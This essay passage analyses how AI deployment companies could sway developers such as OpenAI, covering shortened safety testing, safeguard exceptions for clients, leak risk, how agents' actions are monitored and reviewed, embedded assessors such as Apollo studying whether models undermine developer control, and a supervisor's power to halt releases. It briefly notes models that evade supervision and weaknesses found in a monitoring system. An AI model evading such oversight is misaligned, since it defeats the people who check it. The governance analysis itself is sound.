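Anthropic refused a powerful customer before Ode existed. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic would not allow it to be used for domestic mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. According to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*, President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary directed that the company be labelled a supply-chain risk.

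OpenAI reversed one of its refusals. In August it told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. OpenAI cited stronger protections in the contract and better safeguards of its own. The agreement's terms aren't public, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI got what it wanted or decided that it wanted the business.

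No deployment company is known to have opposed the developer in any of these cases. The Deployment Company may have had little reason to object, since it was still choosing its first clients when the Wall Street Journal described it. The decisions therefore show that OpenAI and Anthropic can put safety or principle before sales, but not who would win a dispute with a deployment company. A better test would come in a few years, if OpenAI wanted to delay a model that hundreds of the Deployment Company's clients were waiting for.

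### How this could lead to a catastrophe

Release dates are the most direct link to catastrophic risk. If a developer cuts two months of testing to satisfy clients, it may miss a dangerous capability or a tendency to evade supervision. The danger is greater when one model soon replaces another. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra 19 days after it opened GPT-6 to everyone, which would be too little time for even a six-week outside review.

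Exceptions to safeguards are less visible than release dates. A drug company may ask for a model without some of the filters that block questions about viruses, and it may have a good reason. An engineer who works at the drug company every day is likely to sympathise. If OpenAI grants the request, the next drug company can ask for the same terms, and after 50 exceptions the filters protect much less than OpenAI's published policy suggests.

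Some models are dangerous enough that the number of users matters. The Insider's *OpenAI запустила ChatGPT Wallet* reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber in early November and put it in the company's highest risk category. OpenAI judges that the model can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended critical systems without human help. A bank could use it to repair its own systems, but a criminal who stole access could use it to attack a hospital or power grid.

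Suppose each client with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking it to someone who shouldn't have it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 2 percent with 20 clients and 39 percent with 500. A deployment company that earns money from each new client has a reason to want more clients.

None of these routes requires the deployment company to control the developer. One bad exception might be enough, much as AIG Financial Products brought down AIG without controlling it. But an influential deployment company could also make a catastrophe less likely. Its engineers may be the first to notice that a model misbehaves in real use, and its clients don't want accidents. Which effect is larger depends on what the engineers' managers reward.

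### When AI agents do the work

In the previous section's example, engineers worked in teams of five and would need almost 17 years to serve 2,000 businesses. If AI agents did enough of the work for one engineer to handle an engagement alone, the same staff could serve them in a little over three years, and headcount would become an even worse guide to the unit's importance.

This expansion would also greatly weaken the threat of mass resignation, which forced OpenAI's board to reinstate Altman, because the agents run on the developer's models and can't resign. OpenAI could assign another team to run the same agents if it had the instructions, the client's data and the client's permission. But a dozen people who hold all three can agree on a common demand more easily than 500 engineers can.

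Developers could also monitor agents more closely than they monitor engineers, because software can record every step an agent takes, while no one records every conversation an engineer has with a client. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this would make the developer, as the parent, more likely to be informed, as long as clients let it see the records.

Somebody still has to review the agents' suspicious actions. Suppose the unit's agents take 10 million actions a week and a program marks one in a thousand as suspicious. That leaves 10,000 to check, so if a reviewer can check 500 a week, the developer needs 20 reviewers. With ten times as many agents, it would need 200, unless AI did most of the checking as well.

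The Hugging Face investigation suggests that this is difficult. According to Not For Private Gain, the attack involved more than 17,000 individual actions in one weekend. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They reported that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". In a separate exercise that summer, outside researchers found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

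*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, because disruption can be enough to cause the loss. Similarly, if thousands of agents did things that neither OpenAI nor the Deployment Company wanted, OpenAI could lose some control over its business without the Deployment Company gaining any.

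Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs, and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82 percent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, but warn that a seller of control tools funded the survey. Expiry dates would be particularly useful for limiting costly promises to clients. If every client's agent had to be renewed yearly, a developer could add a new safeguard at renewal without breaking a contract.

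### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An outsider who could see a developer's decisions might notice a deployment company's influence before it became control. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company. The table draws mainly on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length.

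| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour after training | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
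| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, in the summer exercise on monitoring, METR and Redwood Research could publish only a broad summary and couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed. Under the new agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the arrangement.

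Assessors still have far less access than employees. They can't read staff's Slack messages to each other. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

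Employees may also be afraid to talk. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. All three regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. They have a grievance against OpenAI, but anyone who reads the terms can see that they fall short of the promise.

The bigger limitation for judging a deployment company's influence is that all four assessments are about models and technical safeguards. Mowshowitz notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could find that a test was poor without learning that managers had shortened it to please clients. The most relevant plan is for a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, which is meant to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

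### A power to stop a release

The assessors can warn OpenAI and publish some of what they find, but they can't stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this arrangement lacks what makes bank supervision work. Banks can't cut off a supervisor's pay after a disagreement. The supervisor can also escalate in known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally freeze a product or block a dividend.

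One proposal is to place a supervisor inside each AI developer, paid from a common fund that an independent body would run. The supervisor could halt actions on a short published list, such as starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. A contract could create this power before any law required it.

Such a power would weaken a deployment company's leverage, because the people deciding would lose nothing if clients left. The Deployment Company could tell OpenAI's managers that a delay would cost $500 million, and the supervisor could still refuse. However, the list might not cover a safeguard exception for one client unless the exception also let agents out of a test environment. To cover the risks described above, the list would need to include access to the most dangerous models and any large exception to their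 safeguards.

OpenAI already has a similar body in the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. The committee can partly meet this standard. Zico Kolter chairs it, its current powers date from October 2025, and it has formally requested two delays. It does worse on independence, which Rosenbacke and colleagues test by asking who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays. The committee belongs to the Foundation, which shares most of its directors with the Group.

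A supervisor can also have strong powers and not use them. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor inside OpenAI would depend on OpenAI's staff for information, and it might hesitate to stop a release that thousands of businesses were expecting.

The opposite danger is that the supervisor would use its veto to win unrelated concessions, as Japan's army did with its seat in the cabinet. Limiting the veto to a short list of actions and requiring the supervisor to publish its reasons would reduce this danger, since it would have to justify blocking a release in public. The developer could also respond to a veto by doing nothing, whereas the Japanese emperor had to act when he needed a cabinet.
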